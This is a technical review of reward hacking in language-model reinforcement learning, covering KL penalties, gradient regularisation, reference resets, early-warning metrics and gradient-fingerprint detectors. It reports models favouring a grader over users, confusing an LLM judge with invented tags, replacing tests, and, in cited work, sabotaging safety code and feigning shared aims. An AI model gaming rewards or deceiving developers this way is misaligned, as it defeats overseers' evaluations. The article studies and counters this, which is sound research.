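The 87% is close to how often the late version broke the promise before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it much less honest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour more, making it keep its promise most of the time, so its good behaviour depended on what it thought would earn reward.

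A broader set of 14 coding evaluations tested conflicts over harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions followed the grader's preference over the user's or developer's more often. The averages changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become more responsive to the documents. But the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the versions came from a single run.

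Learning specific exploits can also strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack its rewards. The documents shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports broader effects in Anthropic's models. As a model learned to hack coding tasks, its scores on tests of misalignment rose. It cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged code for safety research and pretended to share its developers' aims.

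Reward hacking may depend on the variety of training environments as well as the length of training. A trick that works in only one environment raises reward only when that environment comes up, while reasoning about the grader can raise reward in all of them.

*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start can dominate after training if the environments are varied enough. The variety needed grows roughly as a power of the initial rarity, since the threshold is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The o3 results fit the idea that reward-seeking grows during training, but they don't show whether variety matters, because the versions came from one run and differed in how long they had trained.

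## Gradient regularisation, KL penalties and reference resets

Penalising exploits works only if a monitor can detect them. Developers can also change the training objective to make the policy less likely to learn exploits of any kind. The usual method is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) instead propose gradient regularisation, which steers training away from regions where small changes in the weights cause large changes in the reward. They expect the proxy reward to be less accurate in those regions. Gradient regularisation beat a KL penalty in most of their experiments, all of which used small models.

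### What a KL penalty does to a rare exploit

If training fully optimised the proxy reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the final policy would be

$$\pi_{\rm final}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\rm ref}(y')\,e^{R(y')/\beta}}$$

where $y$ is an answer to a given prompt, $R(y)$ is its proxy reward, and the sum runs over all possible answers. An answer that is rare under the reference model therefore needs a large reward, or a weak penalty, to become common.

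In the LeetCode experiment with Qwen3-4B, 0.09% of answers used or tried to use the loophole before training. Suppose an exploit with that initial probability earns a reward of 1 on a problem that the policy can't solve honestly, and every other answer earns 0. The exploit's probability then rises to 0.7% with $\beta$ at 0.5, to 12% with $\beta$ at 0.2, and to 95% with $\beta$ at 0.1.

The KL penalty limits new skills as much as it limits exploits. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. A correct answer that started out as rare as an exploit would therefore be held back just as much.

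This drawback is easy to see when the reward leaves little to exploit. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, using a rule that checked the final answer as the reward. Adding a KL penalty lowered test accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

### Why flat regions might have more accurate rewards

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

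$$P(a_1\text{ preferred to }a_0)=\sigma\big(R(a_1)-R(a_0)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss measures how badly these probabilities fit the actual preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm BT}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(a_{\rm winner})-R(a_{\rm loser})\big)\big]$$

For a single pair, the loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point higher, 0.69 if it scores both the same, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred answer one point lower.

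Ideally, training would maximise the proxy reward minus this loss, measured on the policy's current answers. But that would require new preference judgements throughout the run. Ackermann and colleagues penalise the squared gradient norm instead:

$$\max_\theta\ J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

$J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They justify the substitution in three steps.

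#### The penalty favours flat maxima

Suppose the reward is $-\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$ when a single weight is at distance $x$ from a peak. The gradient is then $-cx$, and a larger curvature $c$ means a sharper peak. At a distance of 0.1, raising the curvature from 1 to 10 raises the squared gradient from 0.01 to 1. Noisy updates keep the weight from settling exactly at the peak, so the penalty on the squared gradient is a hundred times larger near the sharper peak at the same distance.

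The penalty has its greatest effect on the way up either peak and none at the very top, where the gradient is zero. For a single weight, the slope of the penalised objective is $J'(1-2\gamma J'')$, so the penalty slows the climb where the slope is getting steeper, as at the foot of a sharp peak, and speeds it up near the top, where the slope is levelling off. This suggests that gradient regularisation is better at keeping a policy away from an exploit than at removing one it has already learned.

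#### Flat maxima make similar answers score similarly

The proof treats an answer as a point in space. The policy draws each answer from a Gaussian distribution around a mean that depends on the weights. Changing the weights moves the mean, so if small changes in the weights barely affect the reward, small changes in the answer should barely affect it too.

Call two answers a sharp pair if they lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$. Ackermann and colleagues show that at least one answer in such a pair must lie further from the mean than

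$$r=\frac{1}{s}\Big(\frac{K}{\delta}-G\Big),\qquad G=\frac{\hat L}{D}+\frac{sD}{2}+s\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert$$

Here $\hat L$ is the most reward the policy can lose when its mean moves by up to $D$, $s$ limits how quickly the slope of the proxy reward can change, and $Z$ is an answer's random offset from the mean. A flatter maximum has a smaller $\hat L$, which makes $r$ larger and sharp pairs rarer. With $K$, $\delta$, $D$ and the average offset all equal to 1 and $s=0.1$, reducing $\hat L$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises $r$ from 3.5 to 7.5.

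#### Sharp pairs mean that the proxy reward is wrong

The last step assumes that the true reward changes gradually, by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The true rewards of two answers within $\delta$ of each other can then differ by at most $L\delta$. If their proxy rewards differ by more than $K$, and $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the reward model must be overstating the difference. This gives a lower bound on the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond what the true reward itself would have:

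$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm BT}(\text{proxy})-\mathcal{L}_{\rm BT}(\text{true})\ \ge\ 2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair})$$

The bound follows because the excess loss equals the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, which is at least twice the square of their difference. Suppose $L\delta$ is 0.5 and $K$ is 2. People would then prefer the better answer at most 62% of the time, but the reward model predicts that they will prefer the answer it scores higher at least 88% of the time. Each sharp pair therefore adds at least 0.13 to the loss, and if 10% of pairs are sharp, the average excess loss is at least 0.013.

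Under the bound, sharp pairs prove that the reward model is inaccurate, but a reward model without them can be inaccurate too. For example, a reward model that gave every answer the same score would be useless despite having no sharp pairs.

### The algorithm and its cost

To penalise the gradient norm, the software needs to know how the gradient changes as the weights change. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, contains this information, but for a model with 1.5 billion weights it would have more than $2\times10^{18}$ entries. The algorithm estimates only the product of the Hessian and the gradient:

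1. Sample answers and score them as usual.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, $g_1$. The loss is the negative of the reward objective.
3. Shift the weights by $\varepsilon g_1$, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. This moves them towards lower reward.
4. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights, $g_2$, using the same answers and rewards.
5. Restore the original weights and update them with $g_1+\gamma\,(g_2-g_1)/\varepsilon$.

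On the sharp peak in the example, $g_1$ is 1. The shift moves the weight from 0.1 to 0.101, so $g_2$ is 1.01 and the estimate is (1.01 − 1)/0.001 = 10, which is the curvature times the gradient. If $\gamma$ is 0.03, the correction adds 30% to the gradient on the sharp peak and 3% on the flat one.

The researchers shifted only the parameters of the transformer blocks, not the input embeddings or output layer, and limited the norm of both gradients to 10. Their value of $\gamma$ applies to the published code, which gives the correction twice as much weight as the formula in the paper does.

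Strictly speaking, the policy should generate new answers at the shifted weights. In a test with Pythia 1B, however, reusing the old answers worked better, scoring 58.4% at its best setting, compared with 53.0% for new answers and 54.6% for old answers with an importance-sampling correction. The researchers ran each setting only once, but their explanation, that new answers make the gradient estimate noisier, is sensible.

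Reusing answers also means the method adds little time to each step. In the MATH experiments, which ran on eight GH200 GPUs, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds on average. Gradient regularisation lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, so each step took about 1% longer.

### Reference resets

A reference reset replaces the KL penalty's reference model with the current policy. The penalty falls to zero, so the policy can move away from its new starting point. NVIDIA used resets when progress stalled in its long ProRL run. *Scaling Up RL* explains that, without resets, the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy updates.

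Ackermann and colleagues, who usually reset every 200 updates, think this explanation is incomplete. If an overly large KL term were the main problem, a weaker penalty should work just as well. In theory, each fully optimised round between resets multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, before rescaling. After $k$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_k(y)\ \propto\ \pi_1(y)\,e^{kR(y)/\beta}$$

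where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy. A single run with a penalty of $\beta/k$ has the same optimum, so five rounds at 0.3 should match one run at 0.06. When the researchers compared these two penalties on Pythia 1B, the proxy rewards were similar at step 1,200, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. Gradually weakening the penalty helped too, though less than resets did.

They attribute this to implicit gradient regularisation, the drift towards flat regions that already occurs in ordinary gradient descent. The drift happens mostly after the reward has levelled off, so long rounds leave time for it. Each reset then lets the policy continue from a flatter region, where the reward model is more accurate.

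The measurements from a Pythia 1B run fit this account. After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient norm, sharpness and Bradley-Terry loss fell together. The researchers estimated sharpness by making 32 random changes to the weights and recording the largest drop in reward. But this is a correlation, and all three might fall simply because the policy settles towards the end of each round.

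*Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes a more cautious claim about reference resets in its final version. The earlier abstract stated that resets implicitly use gradient regularisation. The final abstract states only that resets find flatter regions with more accurate rewards, and the title now has "mitigates" instead of "prevents".

An experiment with explicit gradient regularisation gives better evidence of cause and effect. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to write summaries, stronger regularisation led to a lower Bradley-Terry loss on 4,096 pairs of the policy's own answers. With strong regularisation, the loss fell below its starting value, which they did not see with a KL penalty or resets. However, they measured the total loss, while the theory concerns the excess loss. The total can also fall if the policy's answers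 become easier to rank because they differ more in quality.

NVIDIA's resets may work for a different reason. NVIDIA used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, while Ackermann and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.5. NVIDIA also reset the optimiser each time.

### Results on summaries and instructions

For the main test of resets, the researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8B "gold" reward model labelled the data for the smaller reward models used in training and later judged the results. The table shows how often the model's summary beat the reference summary, in percent.

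| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| GRPO with a fixed KL penalty | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| GRPO with reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets gained 8 to 16 points on three of the models and made almost no difference on the fourth.

The paper doesn't directly compare resets with explicit gradient regularisation on this task, but its other tests suggest that resets did better. In the test of answer reuse with Pythia 1B, the best result for gradient regularisation at any strength was 58.4%. If that figure is the same win rate, it is lower than the 62.2% for the fixed KL penalty and much lower than the 78.1% for resets. This comparison is tentative because the runs may have differed in length.

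Explicit gradient regularisation did better on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for the reward models and judged the final answers. Training used a batch size of 256 with eight rollouts per prompt. The 1.5B model trained for up to 1,000 steps and the others for up to 500. The table shows percentage win rates against reference answers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
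|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The lead of 6.4 points over the KL penalty for the 3B model is the largest, but it comes from one reward model and one starting policy. For the 1.5B model, the researchers repeated the entire process three times, including training the reward model. The results were:

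| Training | First repeat | Second repeat | Third repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1 | 27.6 | 38.5 |
| Reference resets | 22.3 | 27.1 | 42.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.3 | 29.2 | 40.2 |

Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three repeats, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. Reference resets beat both in the third repeat, which had the most accurate reward model. This fits the theory, since an accurate reward model leaves less to exploit. But three repeats can't establish how accurate the reward model must be for resets to overtake gradient regularisation.

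The researchers also stopped each AlpacaFarm run early, based on its win rate during training, so the results show how good a model each method can produce, but not whether that model would collapse if trained for another thousand steps.

### Preventing a policy from fooling its judge

The clearest cases of reward hacking occurred on GSM8K. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored each answer for correctness from 1 to 5, instead of a rule. Its input contained the problem, the policy's reasoning and answer, and the correct solution. The table shows percentage accuracy on test problems, with results from the rule-based reward for comparison. The 0.5B figures are averages over three random seeds.

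| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply while the 0.5B model's true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The 1.5B model finished at 1.9%, far worse than before training.

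Gradient regularisation prevented most of this damage, but even with it, models trained on the judge's scores did worse than those trained with the rule, by 8 points for the 1.5B model and 15 points for the 0.5B model.

The comparison with the KL penalty is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers did not tune the strength of either method for these tasks but used conservative values from their earlier experiments. They tried two learning rates each for gradient regularisation and for training without regularisation, but report only one for the KL penalty. A better-tuned KL penalty might close some of the 12-point gap at 1.5B.

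Even the rule-based reward had a weakness, because it gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 more for passing formatting checks. Without regularisation, the 0.5B model scored better on formatting but worse on accuracy than with gradient regularisation. A developer could also address this directly by giving formatting less weight.

Gradient regularisation can also let a smaller judge replace a larger one. The 0.5B policy reached about the same accuracy with the 1.5B judge and gradient regularisation as with a 4B judge without it. Training took 84 minutes with the smaller judge and 88 with the larger one.

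### A difference that appeared only after step 250

The most relevant result for longer runs comes from MATH, on which Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps with a rule-based reward, a batch size of 1,024 and eight rollouts per prompt. Overall accuracy rose from 46.3% to 57.6% with gradient regularisation and to 54.8% without it. They grouped the test questions by how accurate the original model had been on questions of the same topic and level. The table shows accuracy in percent.

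| Original accuracy | Start | Step 250, none | Step 1,000, none | Step 250, regularised | Step 1,000, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 11.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| 20–40% | 31.9 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 39.8 | 41.8 |
| 40–60% | 49.1 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| 60–80% | 68.0 | 76.2 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 76.5 |
| Over 80% | 83.0 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 89.2 |

At step 250, the two runs differed by less than one point in every group. Over the next 750 steps, the unregularised run got worse on all but the easiest questions, while the regularised run improved in every group. A study that stopped at step 200 would probably have found no benefit from regularisation.

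Ackermann and colleagues interpret the decline as a form of reward hacking, in which the policy concentrates on easy questions. The results support this only partly, because the second-easiest group lost the most, 2.3 points, while the hardest group lost only 0.9. The training reward also depended mainly on correct answers, so getting more questions wrong was not a way to score well. General instability late in training would also explain the decline. The experiment had no run with a KL penalty or reference resets, so it doesn't show whether those would also have prevented the decline.

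### Where the theory may not apply

Language models choose one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, whereas the proof assumes that answers are drawn from a Gaussian distribution. It also assumes that the spread of answers stays the same, but entropy usually falls during training. The proof gives only an upper limit on how far the mean answer can safely move, and a guarantee of robustness would need a lower limit.

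The assumption that similar answers deserve similar rewards is a bigger problem for mathematics. "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 13" differ by one character, but only one can be correct. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps using the model's internal representations, which might place the two answers far apart. They did not test whether any such distance satisfies the assumption.

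The most serious limitation is that a flat maximum can still be wrong. The researchers warn that gradient regularisation could even cause reward hacking in that case, though they did not see this happen and know of no proxy reward with this property. The LeetCode loophole seems a plausible candidate. Once a policy almost always replaces the tests, nearly every rollout earns full reward, and a small change in the weights should not alter that, so the gradient and the penalty would both be close to zero.

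A low gradient norm does not show that a policy is behaving well, because the reward gradient vanishes when every answer in a group gets the same reward, whether the answers are all honest or all exploits. A high norm is ambiguous too. The norm rose as hacking began in the GSM8K run with a judge, but a mismatch between the sampling and training software can also cause spikes. The direction of the gradient may be more informative than its size. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the direction to identify individual exploits.

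### Related methods from other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments on reward hacking. Two groups have tested related methods, but they measured other things.

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) used sharpness-aware minimisation, which shifts the weights a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, then updates the original weights with the gradient from the shifted point. This is close to the special case of the algorithm above where $\gamma = \varepsilon$, which cancels $g_1$ and leaves only $g_2$.

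They applied it every tenth step while training small models on 7,500 MATH problems, with six rollouts per prompt and three random seeds. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, Flat-RLVR | 256 attempts, GRPO | 256 attempts, Flat-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.6 | 15.2 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
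| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5 | 18.2 | 59.4 | 61.4 |

The share of problems the models solved at least once in 256 attempts rose by about two percentage points, while accuracy with one attempt stayed the same or fell slightly. The benefit was greater variety in the correct answers. The two-point gain was small compared with the uncertainty, which was about ±3 points for the Qwen 1.5B model.

Kim and colleagues found that searching for flat regions can itself make training collapse. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with a shift of constant size, the reward fell to zero partway through. Gradually shrinking the shift over the run prevented this. In a test with the Qwen 1.5B model, using the method without their adjustments reduced single-attempt accuracy from 15.2% to 9.8%.

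Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, reduce the gradient norm without computing a second gradient. Their method, GRPO-SG, gives less weight to unlikely tokens, which contribute the most to the gradient because a token's contribution is roughly proportional to one minus its probability.

Le and colleagues also tested agents that answer questions by searching. Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 13.8% with GRPO to 27.3% with GRPO-SG for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 35.2% to 40.2% for Qwen3-4B. It is unclear how much flatness contributed to these gains, because a simpler method that also gives unlikely tokens less weight reached 23.3% with Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers did not measure reward hacking, so the higher scores don't show that GRPO-SG would stop an agent from exploiting its reward.

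Reweighting tokens may also have a drawback in mixture-of-experts models. Dong and colleagues found that reducing the weight of unlikely tokens widened the mismatch between sampling and training software in one such 30B model. The GRPO-SG experiments used only dense models, so they did not test for this.

### Longer runs and agents

No published work has tested explicit gradient regularisation against reward hacking in runs longer than 1,000 steps, or in agents that act over several turns. Some GRPO variants in the ScaleRL study became unstable after roughly 2,300 updates, well beyond the length of the longest run with explicit gradient regularisation.

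Resets have been tested over more steps. NVIDIA used them throughout its 2,000-step run, but it also changed other settings, and it used the resets to try to restore progress on rewards that are fairly hard to exploit.

The LeetCode loophole would be an easy setting for further tests of gradient regularisation, because hacking becomes dominant there within about 100 steps and a perfect check for it already exists. If gradient regularisation failed to delay the hacking, that would suggest it works mainly against fragile tricks, such as confusing a judge with brackets, and not against exploits that work every time.

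## Early-warning signals and what to do when they fire

Regularisation and resets make failure less likely but don't rule it out, so developers also need to notice a failing run while they can still save it. This is difficult because every metric in a training log also changes in healthy runs. Researchers have started to test alarms that combine several signals, but only on small numbers of runs.

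### What each signal can show

**Training reward** measures how well the policy scores on the proxy. It often falls too late to serve as a warning, and it rises during reward hacking.

**Held-out accuracy** is closer to what developers want, but small tests are noisy. With 32 test episodes, the standard error can be as high as 8.8 percentage points. Accuracy can also fall because the test itself breaks. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents inside existing agent programs such as Claude Code and OpenHands. In one run, the validation score fell from 0.556 to 0.150 because task setup had failed, and only 60 of 172 attempts reached the final tests.

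**Within-group reward spread** shrinks both when the policy fails at everything and when it masters its training problems. In a successful OpenHands run, the share of groups with no spread rose from 44.7% to 51.4% over three passes through the data. Logging all-correct and all-wrong groups separately distinguishes the two cases.

Entropy falls when exploration stops, but also when a policy becomes confident for good reasons. The Mirrored Entanglement Index, which tracks the loss of solution methods, gives a very early warning of collapse but doesn't show when it will come.

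**Answer length** is just as ambiguous. In the same OpenHands run, average length rose from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens, mostly because the agent took more turns. The share of answers that hit the length limit is more informative.

**KL divergence from the reference model** measures how far the policy has moved, not whether it has improved.

**The gradient norm** can spike before a breakdown, but it also spikes after a harmless reference reset.

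**Sampler-trainer agreement** is the correlation between the log-probabilities that the sampler and the trainer assign to the same tokens. It stayed above 0.98 throughout Du and colleagues' three main runs. A low value can also come from a software bug. An early version of their routing replay shifted every expert choice by one token, which cut the correlation from 0.995 to 0.750.

**The gap between the proxy and an independent score** is the most direct sign of reward hacking. But Verma describes a bug that produces the same gap. If training and evaluation format prompts differently, reward rises while the evaluation score falls. Formatting errors that appear only in evaluation indicate this bug.

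The table groups these signals by the failure they can reveal. Most of the lead times come from one to three runs.

| Failure | Signals | Lead time | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration stops | Entropy falls while reward stays flat | 30 to 100 steps, by Verma's rule of thumb | Entropy falls as a policy improves |
| Rollouts become too similar | Within-group reward spread falls | 50 steps on FrozenLake with PPO, none on Sokoban | The policy has mastered its training problems |
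| An agent games a side reward | Entropy has fallen, the side score is near its maximum and episodes reach their limit | 13, 53 and 73 steps | At most one in eleven healthy runs |
| An agent stops using tools | Turns per episode and answer length fall | Turns had halved by the time learning stopped | The software can't read the model's tool calls |
| Answers ramble | Answer length and the share cut off rise | Not measured | Agents take more turns as they improve |
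| Sampling and training disagree | Agreement falls, gradient norm spikes | None in one run, where the alarm came four steps late | Replay bugs, reference resets |
| The policy drifts | KL divergence rises | Not measured | KL rises in any run that learns |
| Reward hacking | Training reward rises while an independent score falls | None, because the gap appears after hacking starts | Mismatched prompt formats, broken tests |
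| Performance collapses | Training reward and held-out accuracy fall | None | Small tests, failed task setup |

### Thresholds from a failure catalogue

Verma's book lists failures and the steps at which they typically appear. The table gives the entries most relevant to longer runs.

| Failure | Typical steps | Signs | First fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy collapse | 20–50 | Entropy falls from about 0.4 to below 0.05 | Higher upper clipping limit, Clip-Cov, lower learning rate |
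| Groups all score the same | 30–80 | Reward spread and gradient norm fall | Dynamic sampling, at least 16 rollouts per prompt |
| Repetition that earns reward | 50–150 | KL rises and a separate judge's score falls | Stronger KL penalty, repetition penalty |
| Late collapse | 80–200 | Entropy falls while the learning rate stays at its peak | Decaying learning rate |
| Longer answers without higher accuracy | 100–200 | Tokens per correct answer rise | Different loss averaging, length cap |
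| Drift from the reference model | 100–300 | KL keeps rising while held-out scores fall | Stronger KL penalty, earlier stop |

The last three failures could easily begin after a 100-step study ends. The ranges are rules of thumb from one practitioner's runs on one or a few GPUs, so they may not apply to other batch sizes or learning rates.

Verma also suggests acting when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, or when KL exceeds roughly 0.5. Fixed limits like these transfer poorly between models, so it is safer to compare each run with its own early values. For example, one of the LEGO-RL runs started at an entropy of only 0.134, and its entropy rose as it collapsed, so the entropy limit would probably never have triggered.

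The claim that most failing runs give 30 to 100 steps of warning also fits poorly with the catalogue. Some mixture-of-experts runs fail in under 50 steps, and GSPO fails at the first step when it uses GRPO's clipping range, which is much wider than its own.

### An alarm tested on fourteen other runs

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, a July 2026 study, tested an alarm on runs that were not used to set its thresholds. The study trained Qwen3 agents on ALFWorld's household tasks for 150 steps, with 32 episodes per step. Agents earned a reward of 10 for completing a task and up to 0.1 per episode for predicting what they would observe next.

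This small reward made the policies collapse. When all four episodes in a group failed, nearly all the differences in reward came from the predictions. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnified these differences, as it did with the length penalties. The agents learned to stay where nothing changed and prediction was easy. In the first run with the 4B model, success peaked at 34.4% at step 25, began to fall steadily around step 45, and reached zero at step 85.

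Reducing the prediction reward to a tenth did not help, but removing the division did. Without the division, success averaged 51.6% over the last six checks, compared with 1.0% for the collapsed run and 49.5% for a run without the prediction reward.

Some logged metrics improved after the collapse. A collapsed 1.7B agent made invalid moves 0.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% for a healthy one, so someone tracking only formatting errors would have thought the agent was doing well. But it repeated its previous action 93% of the time.

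The alarm fires once a run has met three conditions, not necessarily at the same step:

1. Entropy has declined.
2. Prediction accuracy has reached at least 95%.
3. Episodes have used at least 95% of the allowed actions.

The thresholds came from four collapsed runs. In fourteen other runs, three of which collapsed, the alarm fired before every collapse, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead of the first validation check that showed the lasting failure. It also fired on one of the eleven runs that had looked healthy in training. That run later scored 38.6% on a larger test, below all three ordinary runs, so the alarm may not have been entirely false.

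There are too few runs to give reliable rates. At 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be as low as 29% and the false-alarm rate as high as 41%. The rule was also partly inspired by two of the healthy runs, and it was never tested on five later collapses.

Entropy alone would have been a misleading warning sign. It dropped to about 0.095 in two runs that never collapsed. In a third run, it reached 0.04 just before the success rate rose from 28% to 59%. After a collapse, it rose again to between 0.39 and 0.52, so normal entropy doesn't show that a policy is healthy.

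The alarm is also specific to this kind of failure. Two 8B runs collapsed after the researcher trained the model to imitate correct predictions instead of rewarding it for them. In the run with detailed measurements, responses shrank from 179 tokens to 36, but episodes did not consistently reach their limit, so the third condition would not have been met.

### A coding agent that stopped acting

The collapsed LEGO-RL run trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on 449 coding tasks. Over 29 steps, training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 and held-out reward from 0.230 to 0.014. Du and colleagues investigated the collapse with an automated analysis, which they checked against the agent's transcripts.

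Learning stopped at step 17, but sampler-trainer agreement did not fall below 0.95 until step 21. It then fell to 0.851 at step 22. An alarm set at 0.95 would have saved the last eight steps of computing, but it would have fired four steps after learning stopped. Du and colleagues could not tell whether the disagreement had contributed to the collapse or resulted from it.

The number of turns per episode would have been a better warning. It averaged 18.9 over the first five steps, then fell to 9.0 by step 17 and 1.0 by step 25. In one late episode, the model wrote its shell commands as ordinary text and never called a tool. The gradient norm showed no statistically clear trend.

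The same symptom can have a much simpler cause. In another run, all 1,024 episodes ended after one turn because the software that reads tool calls was incompatible with the model. Reading a few transcripts would distinguish the two cases.

### Polarised scores in rubric training

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) report a different signal in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models on open-ended questions, each with its own rubric (a list of yes-or-no criteria). The reward was the share of criteria an answer met. After each round of training, the new policy wrote the rubrics for the next round, so flaws in one round could carry over and grow.

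The researchers tracked polarisation, the share of rewards that were either 0 or at least 0.99. If $P_n$ is the polarisation in round $n$, their rule is to stop when

$$P_n>\max(0.15,\ 2P_{n-1})$$

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, polarisation was 0.096, 0.054 and 0.195 in the first three rounds. The third value exceeded the round-three limit of 0.15, which under the rule meant stopping. The researchers deliberately continued training, and the average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in round four. Training failed completely in round five.

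The warning came one round ahead, and a 14B model showed the same pattern. Each round covered 1,000 questions five times, so a round is much longer than a step.

Two models are weak evidence for the threshold. Under the doubling rule, once polarisation reaches 0.195, the next round's limit rises to 0.39, so a developer who ignores the first alarm may not get a second. The measure is also useless for rewards that are always 0 or 1, because every score is then extreme.

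### Detecting hacks from gradients

A policy can exploit a reward while writing reasoning that looks honest. The gradient fingerprints of Wang and colleagues look for differences in how the model processes such answers. The method has four steps:

1. Find the five layers that change the model's internal representation the most.
2. Add small LoRA matrices to these layers, and compute the gradient that would make the answer more likely.
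3. Compress the gradient with a fixed random projection, and scale it to length 1. The result is the answer's fingerprint.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters. A reviewer then reads the 16 answers closest to each centre and decides which cluster contains the hacks.

Each answer then gets a score between 0 and 1:

$$S=\frac{e^{-d_{\rm hack}}}{e^{-d_{\rm hack}}+e^{-d_{\rm honest}}}$$

Here $d_{\rm hack}$ and $d_{\rm honest}$ are the squared distances from the fingerprint to the hack and honest centres. If $d_{\rm hack} = 0.5$ and $d_{\rm honest} = 1.0$, the score is 0.62, which suggests a hack.

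Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most hacks and raises few false alarms. Fingerprints scored about 80% on both programming and logic problems. TRACE, which checks how early in its reasoning a model can already give the rewarded answer, scored about 60%. A language model that read the reasoning scored 40% on logic and 10% on programming. The comparison slightly favours fingerprints, because only fingerprints used inspected examples.

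The mathematics problems contained the correct answer disguised as an ID number. Fingerprints detected this shortcut reliably from the earliest checkpoints, before hacking became dominant around step 20. They became less accurate once more than 90% of answers were hacks, because the clustering tends to form groups of similar size. For the same reason, they would probably miss an exploit that appears in one answer per thousand. Strong language models reviewed the clusters, so the study did not test how well people would label them.

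### Estimating exploits before they appear

Direct sampling is a poor way to study exploits that are extremely rare. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate their frequency with importance sampling. The researchers trained a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then had the copy write reasoning for new answers. They gave the opening words of this reasoning to the original model and let it continue. The estimated exploit rate is

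$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

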